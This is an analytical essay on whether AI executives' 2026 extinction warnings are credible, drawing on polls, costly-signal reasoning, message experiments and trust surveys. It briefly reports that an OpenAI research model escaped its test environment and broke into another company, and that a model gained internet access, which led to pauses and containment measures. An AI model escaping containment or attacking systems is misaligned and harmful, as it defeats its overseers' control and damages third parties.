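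Because the president dislikes regulation, his concession is stronger evidence of danger than his earlier denial was of safety. But he also had an electoral reason to make it. In October, a month before the midterm elections, 67% of American adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

### The dispute over the evaluators

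The press mostly repeated the suspicions of 2023 about advertising, distraction and regulatory capture. Karpf did better by examining the embedded evaluators, the one part of Amodei's plan that was supposed to require a sacrifice from Anthropic.

Amodei had compared the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI companies' backers pay them as well as Anthropic pays its engineers, they depend on the industry. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside those engineers, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before Enron collapsed.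 Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

If they are right, the signal is weak. Letting inspectors in shows that a company has little to hide only if the inspectors can find things and tell people about them. A company with secrets has much less to fear from an inspector it can send away.

Amodei had already asked governments to require other companies to give the same access. In November he proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A law would answer Karpf's point about enforcement, but it wouldn't by itself settle who pays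 the evaluators or where they work next.

Specialists outside the companies disagreed about the danger. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype about extinction was "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security at a think tank, said, "People’s intuition that we’re doing something dangerous is right". Neither runs an AI company, so someone worried about the chief executives' motives has more reason to listen to these two.

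### What Americans told pollsters

At least five polls about AI came out in the month after the essay. Politico's, published on 16 September, is the only one known to have asked directly about the warners' motives. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that only 26% of the more than 2,000 adults polled thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" it could.

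The poll shows that the advertising theory is less popular among the public than among commentators. Landymore's conclusion that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying" goes too far, because someone can think that Amodei means what he says but is mistaken, or have no view of his motives.

The pollsters who asked about the pace of AI offered people different choices:

| Poll and publication date | Choice | Result |
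|---|---|---|
| Politico, 16 September | Whether AI is now so advanced that development should pause | 48% agreed |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 22 September | Whether slowing development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Four options for what American AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

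CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Most respondents also worried that models would act on their own to harm people.

Support for doing something about the pace ranges from 48% to 77%, depending on the wording. The Reuters/Ipsos figure looks low mainly because about a third of respondents were unsure or didn't answer. About 80% of those who gave an opinion thought slowing down would be good.

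There is no sign in these numbers that three years of warnings have made a pause more popular. In April 2023, between 51% and 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, compared with 48% in Politico's poll. The comparison is rough, because the pause Politico asked about had no time limit and may have sounded more drastic.

Democratic voters have also become more worried about AI than Republican voters. In May 2023, more Trump voters (70%) than Biden voters (60%) saw AI as a threat to humanity. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. Politico published its poll only two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, so the remark can hardly have caused much of the change. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

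### Comparing earlier waves

Few published polls compare answers to the same question before and after the September statements. Those that do show small changes or none, which suggests that the statements did not change many minds.

Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 what effect AI is having on society. In September, 39% called it negative, up from 36% in August and the highest so far, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be roughly 4 points, so opinion may not have changed. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll.

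Neither question was about extinction. People could become much more afraid of losing control of AI in 2030 without thinking worse of what it does for them now, so the flat results don't rule out an effect. Jain reported a June poll in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The gap between that figure and Politico's two-thirds doesn't show that fear more than doubled, because "likely" is a much higher bar than "at least a moderate chance".

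Even a large change would have been hard to attribute to the company heads. Americans had heard about the Hugging Face attack in July, Coxon's resignation on 8 September, the essay on 12 September, Trump's dismissal two days later and the UN speeches on 23 September. A survey taken afterwards measures the combined effect of these events and everything else in the news. None of these pollsters compared people who had read the executives' statements with similar people who hadn't.

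Many people seem to have had their own reasons to worry. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing it, although runaway agents had dominated the month's news. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, talked to the Associated Press about self-driving trucks and the 1984 film *The Terminator*.

### Concerned about AI, distrustful of its makers

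The autumn's most quoted pair of numbers came from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% trusted those leaders a lot.

Since 73% of adults were concerned and 74% distrusted company heads, at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. That is at least 64% of the concerned group (47 out of 73). So about half the country shares the worry that Amodei and Altman express without trusting either of them.

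The figures don't show that the warning persuaded these people despite their distrust of its source. Some were probably worried already. Others may distrust the companies because they think AI is dangerous, or their distrust could make them more worried about AI, since it is more dangerous if careless people build it. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% of adults worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, which fits both of these explanations. A chief executive who announces that his product might escape human control gives listeners reason to fear the product and also to think less of him for selling it.

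Distinguishing these explanations would at least require knowing whether distrustful people were more or less concerned than trusting ones. If trust made no difference, about 54% of adults would be both concerned and distrustful (73% of 74%). A higher figure would suggest that distrustful people are more concerned, and a lower one that people who trust the leaders are more inclined to share the leaders' fears.

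Trust can also mean more than belief, since respondents might think a chief executive is truthful about the danger and still not trust him to put safety before money. In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risks. His warnings resonated with many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risks. Several mentioned, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

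"Concerned" is also a mild word. Nearly half of Quinnipiac's 73% (35 points) were only "somewhat" concerned about something AI could "potentially" do. A person could reasonably give that answer whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On the fourth day of the pause, Altman spoke to the Security Council about losing control of AI. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

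OpenAI can't recover the training time it lost by pausing, but the pause is still weak evidence of sincerity. Two months earlier, its agents had broken into another company, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, new laws and angry customers. OpenAI therefore had a reason to pause whatever Altman believed about extinction. If a sincere company would pause after such an incident 95% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time (both rates are invented), a listener who had thought the two equally likely would become only 54% confident that OpenAI was sincere.

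The incident is more informative than the pause, because no company gains by admitting that a model got through its containment again. The admission supports the claim that containment is difficult, no matter who makes that claim.

OpenAI also now runs frontier training without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release. These changes are installment costs, because they slow research for as long as OpenAI keeps them up. Employees can see whether it does, but outsiders mostly have to take its word. One exception is OpenAI's claim that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which an independent evaluator could easily test by giving the order and timing the response.

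### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

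Amodei said that no particular security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). If so, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pause, because it lacks one obvious alternative explanation. If a sincere company would delay in such circumstances 30% of the time and an insincere one 10%, a listener who initially thought the company 50% likely to be sincere would raise that estimate to 75%. But other explanations remain, and they differ from one measure to the next.

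| Measure | Kind of cost | Who can check it | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Installment, after a public pledge | The evaluators | A good reputation; a rule that would burden rivals more |
| Training delay | Tied hands at first, then sunk as the weeks pass | Staff and evaluators | Security work that was due anyway; a shortage of chips; the coming share sale |
| Release pause | Installment, paid in lost sales | Anyone can see whether a new model is on general sale | Fear of liability; too little computing power to serve new customers |
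| 14-day rule | Installment, paid with each new model | Staff and evaluators | Time to find faults in a new model before relying on it |

The release pause is the easiest to verify and probably the most painful for a company about to sell shares. But Anthropic decides when its own filters are good enough, so it can end the pause whenever it becomes too burdensome. The 14-day rule looks less burdensome. If the company finished four frontier models a year, the waits would total 56 days, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The burden of the training delay falls between the two, because smaller-scale research continues.

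Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the delay costs. Suppose it loses the company $3 billion in later sales. Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion in September, so a 0.3% rise in its valuation would offset that loss. An insincere company would make the same announcement if it expected a reputation for caution to raise its valuation by more than 0.3%. But investors might lower the company's valuation because the delay lets rivals gain ground, and then the delay would cost more than the lost sales.

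Amodei's theory of how Anthropic influences its competitors, which he calls the "Race to the Top", makes this problem worse. In his account, responsible practices attract talented staff, and sometimes customers and good press, so other companies copy them. When a candidate accepts a job because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He presents the race as a way to make the whole industry safer, and it may be one. But if caution attracts staff and customers, an insincere company would choose it too.

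He also writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. CSET's example of the delayed first release of Claude supports this claim in at least one case. Such sacrifices are harder to explain as publicity stunts if they began when few people outside the industry had heard of the company. Karpf, who thinks Anthropic is now winning the race, could answer that the leader can slow down briefly without losing its lead.

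### Two or three days

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is only about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect might be so small because delaying one training run wouldn't stop progress from other sources, such as other companies and Anthropic's smaller experiments.

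The number comes from a model of the future, which nobody can observe yet, so it is better read as "very little" than as a measurement. The forecasters are interested parties too. They want AI to slow down and might like to show that voluntary steps fall short, but the same interest could have led them to praise a company for doing what they ask.

The delay can be evidence about Anthropic even if it does little for the world, a distinction critics would miss if they used the estimate to call it an empty gesture. Burning money in the street would be a costly signal even though it helped nobody. The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei's stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of extra work might do that even if the timetable barely changes.

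The estimate changes what a sincere company head could hope to gain. If one company's delay barely slows the danger, much of its value must come from persuading others, and Amodei calls his measures a "demonstration of our belief" in the laws he proposes. Governments and competitors are therefore the audience that matters. If none of them follows, Anthropic will have gained only better security and a few days of delay.

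Altman published his own warning within hours of Amodei's November essay. He called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, but insisted it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". He announced no new delay with the statement, though OpenAI's earlier pauses and safety rules were already in place. Landymore compared the news to a headline in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and wrote of Altman's worry about the speed of AI, "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

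Anthropic has set itself a clearer test than OpenAI has. It plans to begin pretraining in January, after a delay of "at least six weeks" that it could extend. If the security and alignment work behind the delay isn't finished by then, the company will have to either wait longer or start without it, and the embedded evaluators should be able to see which it does.

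## Tests of AI risk messages with different speakers

Dario Amodei's warning and the attack on Hugging Face were both in the news in autumn 2026, so polls couldn't show which one Americans were reacting to. That summer, the research firm Engagious had tested company heads' warnings and an account of the attack separately. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script as they listened.

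In the first round, Engagious told listeners that they should worry about future catastrophes because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Engagious says this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified.

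This is roughly what Bayes' rule would predict for listeners who think company heads would warn of danger regardless of the facts. A real attack can still shift their views, because who describes it matters much less.

But Engagious changed other parts of the script too. The new version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which wasn't very compelling because people who use AI didn't think it was true of them. The replacement, a claim that AI is dehumanising, scored much better. Engagious' strategy was to win listeners' trust with present-day concerns and then use it to introduce catastrophic ones, so a better opening could have made the later passage more convincing regardless of its content.

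Focus groups are also small, and their members hear each other's opinions. Engagious' summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so readers can't tell how large the "sizable" effect was or whether chance could explain it. The gap between liberals and conservatives may not reflect trust in the three men, because liberals may already have been more worried about AI, as Democrats were in that autumn's polls.

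Disbelieving the company heads made little difference to what people wanted the government to do. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including federal testing of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised much longer lives, more food, a stronger economy and an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants didn't believe many of these claims. Engagious calls this the opposition script, but an actual opponent might have written a better one.

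### The same text from a scientist and a journalist

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read one of four short texts or nothing. Two texts explained how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and the other two warned that AI could use as much electricity as whole countries. Within each pair, one text credited the claim to a scientist and the other to a news article, and the rest of the wording was almost identical. The experiment therefore varied the speaker and the content independently.

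Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. Those who had read nothing gave it 8.5 on average. The table shows how much each text changed that rating.

| What the text claimed | Credited to a scientist | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI can save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses enormous amounts of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message moved people by 20 to 30 points and the speaker by 2 at most. Of the 14 outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the speaker clearly affected only one, the appeal of AI-enabled fridges. Even if the speaker had no effect on any outcome, 14 independent tests would have about an even chance of producing at least one such result by accident.

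Speakers may still matter. The news articles were reporting scientists' work, so readers had little reason to trust one version more than the other. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, compared Oppenheimer with Pravda as sources. Neither the scientist nor the journalist had an obvious stake in the claim, and the texts didn't prompt readers to think about motives. Under similar conditions, the French and Dutch doctors in the drug-funding trials hardly reacted to a company's name.

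The warning also affected opinions on subjects it didn't mention. People who had read about AI's electricity use rated AI's effect on humanity in general 10.5 points lower than people who had read nothing, while the optimistic text had no clear effect on that rating. This may mean that warnings affect other beliefs more easily than reassurances do. But the optimistic text was mostly about buildings and the warning was about AI as a whole, so the difference in scope could also explain the result.

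### Hawking, Musk and PewDiePie

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that aims to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has tested published articles and videos. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes its first study, in which ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people each saw one item. The items included a video of Musk, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN clip and a CNBC article about Stephen Hawking's fears. Participants listed the most likely causes of human extinction before and after seeing the item. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% added AI to their list or moved it up.

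The CNN clip did especially well, and one reader of the study suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, found that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that the CNBC article, which was mostly about Hawking, had done no better than average. Kraus thought Barrat was simply a very good speaker.

Throughout the study, each famous person's message had a different text, length and outlet, so no one can tell whether the speaker or the content influenced the participants.

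In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items. About half of the participants who saw items from The Economist, CNN or CNBC became more aware of the danger, compared with about 30% of those who saw the two Fox News items. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the first three outlets, and about 58% trusted Fox. The nonprofit concluded that reputable outlets persuade better. It may be right, but one of the Fox items was a video of the White House responding to concerns about AI, which is not really a warning, and the other was about Geoffrey Hinton, who had better credentials than almost anyone else in the set.

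The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. Commenting on the first study, Peter Wildeford warned that 74% of Prolific's American users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative group might have ranked the outlets differently.

The organisation's interest in the subject doesn't seem to have distorted its reporting much. It reported that a Time article co-written by its director, Otto Barten, raised participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction by only about 4 points, one of the two smallest increases among the seven items.

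### Experts reading experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, recruited 111 people with graduate training or work experience in AI and randomly gave each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading.

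Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant differences between the texts. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, which fits the idea that an eminent academic is more credible than a journalist or a young forecaster. But Russell's argument also differed from the others, so this experiment too varied the speaker and the content together. Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed even a large effect.

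Field quotes only four objections, and they concern the reasoning rather than the authors' motives. One reader complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". None of the four accuses an author of profiting from fear.

### Critics who made AI look more useful

In a Shanghai experiment reported in *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 university students made-up posts criticising AI, in the format of the Chinese social network Weibo. Half of the accounts belonged to people whom a separate group had rated as experts, and half to people with little expertise. Students rated AI as more useful and easier to use after reading criticism from the experts than after reading criticism from the others.

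The advertising theory would predict this if an expert's complaint reminds people how capable AI is. Liu and colleagues copied the profiles of experts from a pool that included executives of leading AI companies, so the comparison may include a few interested parties.

There are simpler explanations. Each invented account had its own two posts, so the experiment again varied the speaker and the wording together. A successful AI professional's profile might also make AI look useful whatever the post says, and no group saw the profiles with neutral posts. A higher usefulness rating also doesn't mean less fear, since someone can think a machine is both very useful and very dangerous. The students also answered questions about their anxiety over AI, such as whether it might harm humans. The emotional intensity of the posts affected those answers whether or not the account looked expert.

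### One speaker, or none

Two more studies often come up in discussions of how to talk about AI risk, but neither can show the effect of a speaker.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. He then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 50% to about 70%.

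The change in the median looks large because the survey offered only seven answer ranges, and the median moved up by one of them. The average rose by 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Everyone heard the same people say the same things, and no comparison group heard a different speaker or nothing at all. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

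Soares, an interested party, helped measure his own persuasiveness, but he and Kestin report a result that doesn't flatter him. Among people who had known only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts are harder to convince, but across the whole audience, the less people had known beforehand, the more their estimates tended to rise. This could reflect either good teaching or a one-sided case that newcomers can't yet challenge.

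The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take an interest in AI risk, tested messages without attributing them to a speaker. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last.

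This test varied only the content of the messages, and it measured how much they motivated people, not how credible people found them. Someone might believe that AI could end humanity and still feel more inclined to sign a petition about jobs. The method also ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages could rank last and still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues did the survey in October 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face gave campaigners a real incident to point to.

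Their result is still indirectly relevant to how much the speaker matters. Some of the messages appealed to consensus instead of describing a harm, and these did worse on jobs and children. The researchers also note that warnings from famous people had barely affected how often the public searched for "AI regulation". Searches rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

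### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the speaker's stake while keeping the words the same. An experiment that did so would need three variables: whether the speaker is the head of an AI company or an academic with no stake, whether the statement is a warning or a reassurance, and whether the speaker lost something by making it. Each of the eight resulting groups would read a text of the same length with the same arguments.

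Researchers can vary what participants know about a speaker's personal risk without inventing anything, if they choose the right person. For example, they could show everyone the same warning from Daniel Kokotajlo and tell only half of them that he had risked losing his OpenAI shares to be free to give it. It is harder to find a real person who has suffered a loss for offering reassurance about AI. Researchers could invent one, such as the head of an AI safety charity who loses her donors after announcing that the danger is smaller than she had thought. But participants have no existing opinion of a fictional person, whereas most listeners already have one of Altman or Musk.

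Researchers who test both warnings and reassurances would have to score how far respondents' views moved towards the statement. If academics are more credible than company heads, their warnings should raise concern more and their reassurances should lower it more. These two effects would cancel out in a plain average of concern, and the speaker would appear not to matter.

Tests of AI risk messages should ask participants separately whether the speaker was sincere and whether the danger is serious, because Wood's experiments suggest that opinions of a speaker change more than opinions about the subject. They should also ask participants afterwards to name the source of the text, as Brodeur and colleagues did, because the answers of people who didn't notice that a chief executive was speaking can't show how much that matters.

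The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose that half of the people who read a warning agree that the danger is serious, and that paying a price raises this to 55%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

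where p is the starting share (0.5) and d is the difference (0.05). The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives 0.5 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group.

The same formula, run backwards, gives the smallest difference that earlier tests could reliably have found on a yes-or-no question with a 50% baseline.

| Test | People per group | What differed between groups | Smallest detectable difference |
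|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | About 430 | Speaker and content, independently | 10 points |
| YouGov's test of the pause letter | About 333 | Whether the question mentioned the letter and its critics | 11 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 50 | Speaker, outlet and text together | 28 points |
| Field | About 22 | Author and text together | 42 points |

These figures slightly understate the precision of the two smallest tests, which asked people the same questions before and after the message. But all four tests could have missed a speaker effect of 5 points, which would matter a great deal in politics.

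In the eight-group design, comparing everyone who read that the speaker had made a sacrifice with everyone who didn't would take about 3,140 people in total. The theory of costly signals suggests that a sacrifice should help a company head more than an academic, whose sincerity was less in doubt. That prediction is more interesting to test, but detecting a 5-point gap between the two effects would take about 12,500 people, four times as many.

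A sample of 12,500 people is large, but Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 for their three experiments on AI headlines. Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant 75 cents. At that rate, 12,500 people would cost about $9,400, plus the recruitment website's fees.

Researchers should probably test AI risk messages with different speakers soon, because people who haven't already heard the warnings are getting harder to find. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who named AI, without prompting, among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

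## Surveys of trust in AI companies and AI scientists

Until someone runs that experiment, we have to rely on trust surveys to estimate how far the public believes Dario Amodei or Jensen Huang. Many exist, but few measure whether respondents believe what AI leaders say. When Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, respondents could have been thinking of the leaders' honesty, their judgement or what they would do for money.

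### What trust questions measure

Pollsters use the word "trust" for at least four things. People can trust a company to make decisions about AI, to behave responsibly, to follow rules, or to tell the truth about the risks. Only the last is directly relevant to whether an audience will believe a warning or a reassurance.

Most surveys of trust don't ask about truthfulness. Anthropic (2026) paid for a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, which asked whom they trusted to make decisions about AI's development and use. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how many Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published yearly by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, cites an Ipsos survey that asked people in 30 countries whether companies that use AI will protect their personal data. That comes close to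 a question about following rules, since many countries have laws on personal data. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes one of the few questions about truthfulness, from a Morning Consult poll of 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026.

| What respondents might trust companies to do | Survey | Share who do |
|---|---|---|
| Make decisions about AI | Anthropic, Americans, late 2025 | 15% |
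| Use AI responsibly | Gallup, Americans, 2026 (businesses in general) | 27% |
| Protect personal data | Ipsos, in Stanford HAI, 30 countries, spring 2025 (companies that use AI) | 48% |
| Be upfront about their products' limitations and risks | Laughlin, Americans, May 2026 (AI companies) | 13% |

These percentages can't be placed on a single scale, because the pollsters asked about different companies in different countries and offered different answers. But the kind of trust pollsters ask about can change which institution looks worse. Anthropic found that fewer Americans trusted AI companies (15%) than the federal government (20%) to make decisions about AI. Laughlin asked whether each of 16 groups could be trusted to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share who said "no" from the share who said "yes". AI companies scored −14, and the federal government scored lowest at −28. An American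 might want officials to have the final say over AI and still expect them to use it badly.

Small changes in question wording also affect survey results. In 2025, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos), and 44% trusted it to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center). Stanford HAI's report includes both figures, and a campaigner could cite whichever suited their argument.

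In August 2023, 82% of American voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A voter could think the executives honest and still object to any company writing its own rules. The poll came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, so the question suited its purpose.

Trust in AI products is different from trust in the companies that make them. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 21% of Americans trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Someone who double-checks everything a chatbot writes may have no view on whether its maker is honest about the dangers of AI.

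### Do people think the companies tell the truth?

In Laughlin's figures, only 13% thought AI companies were upfront about risks, and only 12% agreed that their leaders were "generally credible and trustworthy". But only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run these companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement about the leaders. The low score for credibility therefore reflects a lot of people without a firm opinion. "Credible and trustworthy" also combines two judgements, so someone who thinks that Amodei is truthful about the danger but reckless to go on building has no good answer.

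A third of respondents (33%) said that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks. This is the survey's most useful result because it indicates whether people think the companies understate or exaggerate the risks. Wood's experiment with surprising positions suggests that people who think the companies hide risks would take a company head's warning more seriously than people who suspect hype.

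Laughlin doesn't show which suspicion is more common, because none of the survey's 16 criticisms of AI companies was about exaggerating the danger. Politico asked about that four months later, and 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. The two questions are too different for comparing 33% with 26% to tell us much, but neither figure is a majority.

Quinnipiac University (2025) found a concern similar to Laughlin's complaint about downplaying. In April 2025, 73% of Americans thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 13% disagreed. That question is close to one about honesty, but it covers any business that uses AI, and a company can withhold information about its practices without saying anything false.

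The newest survey question on company heads is vaguer. On 13 November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies. Because the question says "in general", each respondent decides what the leaders should be trustworthy about, so we can't tell from the answers who thinks Altman lies and who thinks he tells the truth but shouldn't be in charge.

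### Whom Americans would ask for guidance

Asking people whose guidance on AI safety they would trust comes closer to measuring belief, because people who follow someone's guidance have to think that person both informed and honest. The Future of Life Institute asked this in the survey it released with its 2025 statement on superintelligence. The communications firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most. AI companies and their leaders scored much lower, and one in five respondents trusted nobody.

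The 69% counts everyone who chose at least one of three options: AI researchers at universities, AI researchers at nonprofits, and international bodies. If the three had been equally popular and people had chosen them independently, each would have needed only about 32% to produce that total (1 − 0.68³ = 0.69). The figure is correct, but it doesn't mean that two-thirds of Americans trust any single one of these groups. The Future of Life Institute is also a nonprofit that works on AI safety, so one of the three options describes people like its own staff.

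The survey's background text may have made respondents slightly more favorable to researchers. It told them that "many AI researchers believe" AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks, and that Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI. If the question about guidance came near the end, as it does in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents had just read text that presented researchers as the people who understand AI and companies as the people racing to build it. But the text also mentioned the "enormous benefits" that supporters of superhuman AI expect, so it wasn't simply a warning.

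Anthropic's survey ranked the groups in the same order, which makes the institute's result more credible. In Anthropic's survey, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, almost three times the share who trusted AI companies. Its wording also favours the experts, because "independent" implies that they have no stake, yet fewer than half of respondents trusted them.

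Anthropic appears to speak against its own interest by reporting that only 15% of Americans trust companies like it to make decisions, but the same page promotes its proposals for mandatory independent testing of the most capable models and a government power to block dangerous ones. Public distrust of AI companies is a good argument for those proposals, and Karpf's complaint was that Anthropic asks for rules it already follows. The survey seems sound. YouGov did the interviews and weighted the sample to match the population, and the margin of error is 0.6 points. The 15% figure doesn't mean that 85% distrust the companies, because Anthropic included people who skipped the question or didn't know in the total.

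### Knowing about AI and thinking you know

Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 things that AI might or might not be able to do. The 24% with the highest scores most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, while the 15% with the lowest scores most often chose technology companies. The lowest-scoring group also trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers for guidance on safety.

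The institute would benefit if people trusted AI companies less the more they learned. However, the test gave respondents a point for saying that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. These are the abilities that people who warn about AI talk about, so a high score partly measures whether someone has heard and accepted the warnings. The test's design would therefore almost guarantee that high scorers are more worried.

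People who merely use AI a lot, or consider themselves experts, answered more like the low scorers. They supported regulation but were more open to letting the companies take part in decisions. Anthropic found a similar pattern among the roughly 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution more than other people did, including AI companies, yet 74% wanted the government involved, compared with 71% overall. Experience with AI may reassure people, or trusting people may be quicker to adopt new tools.

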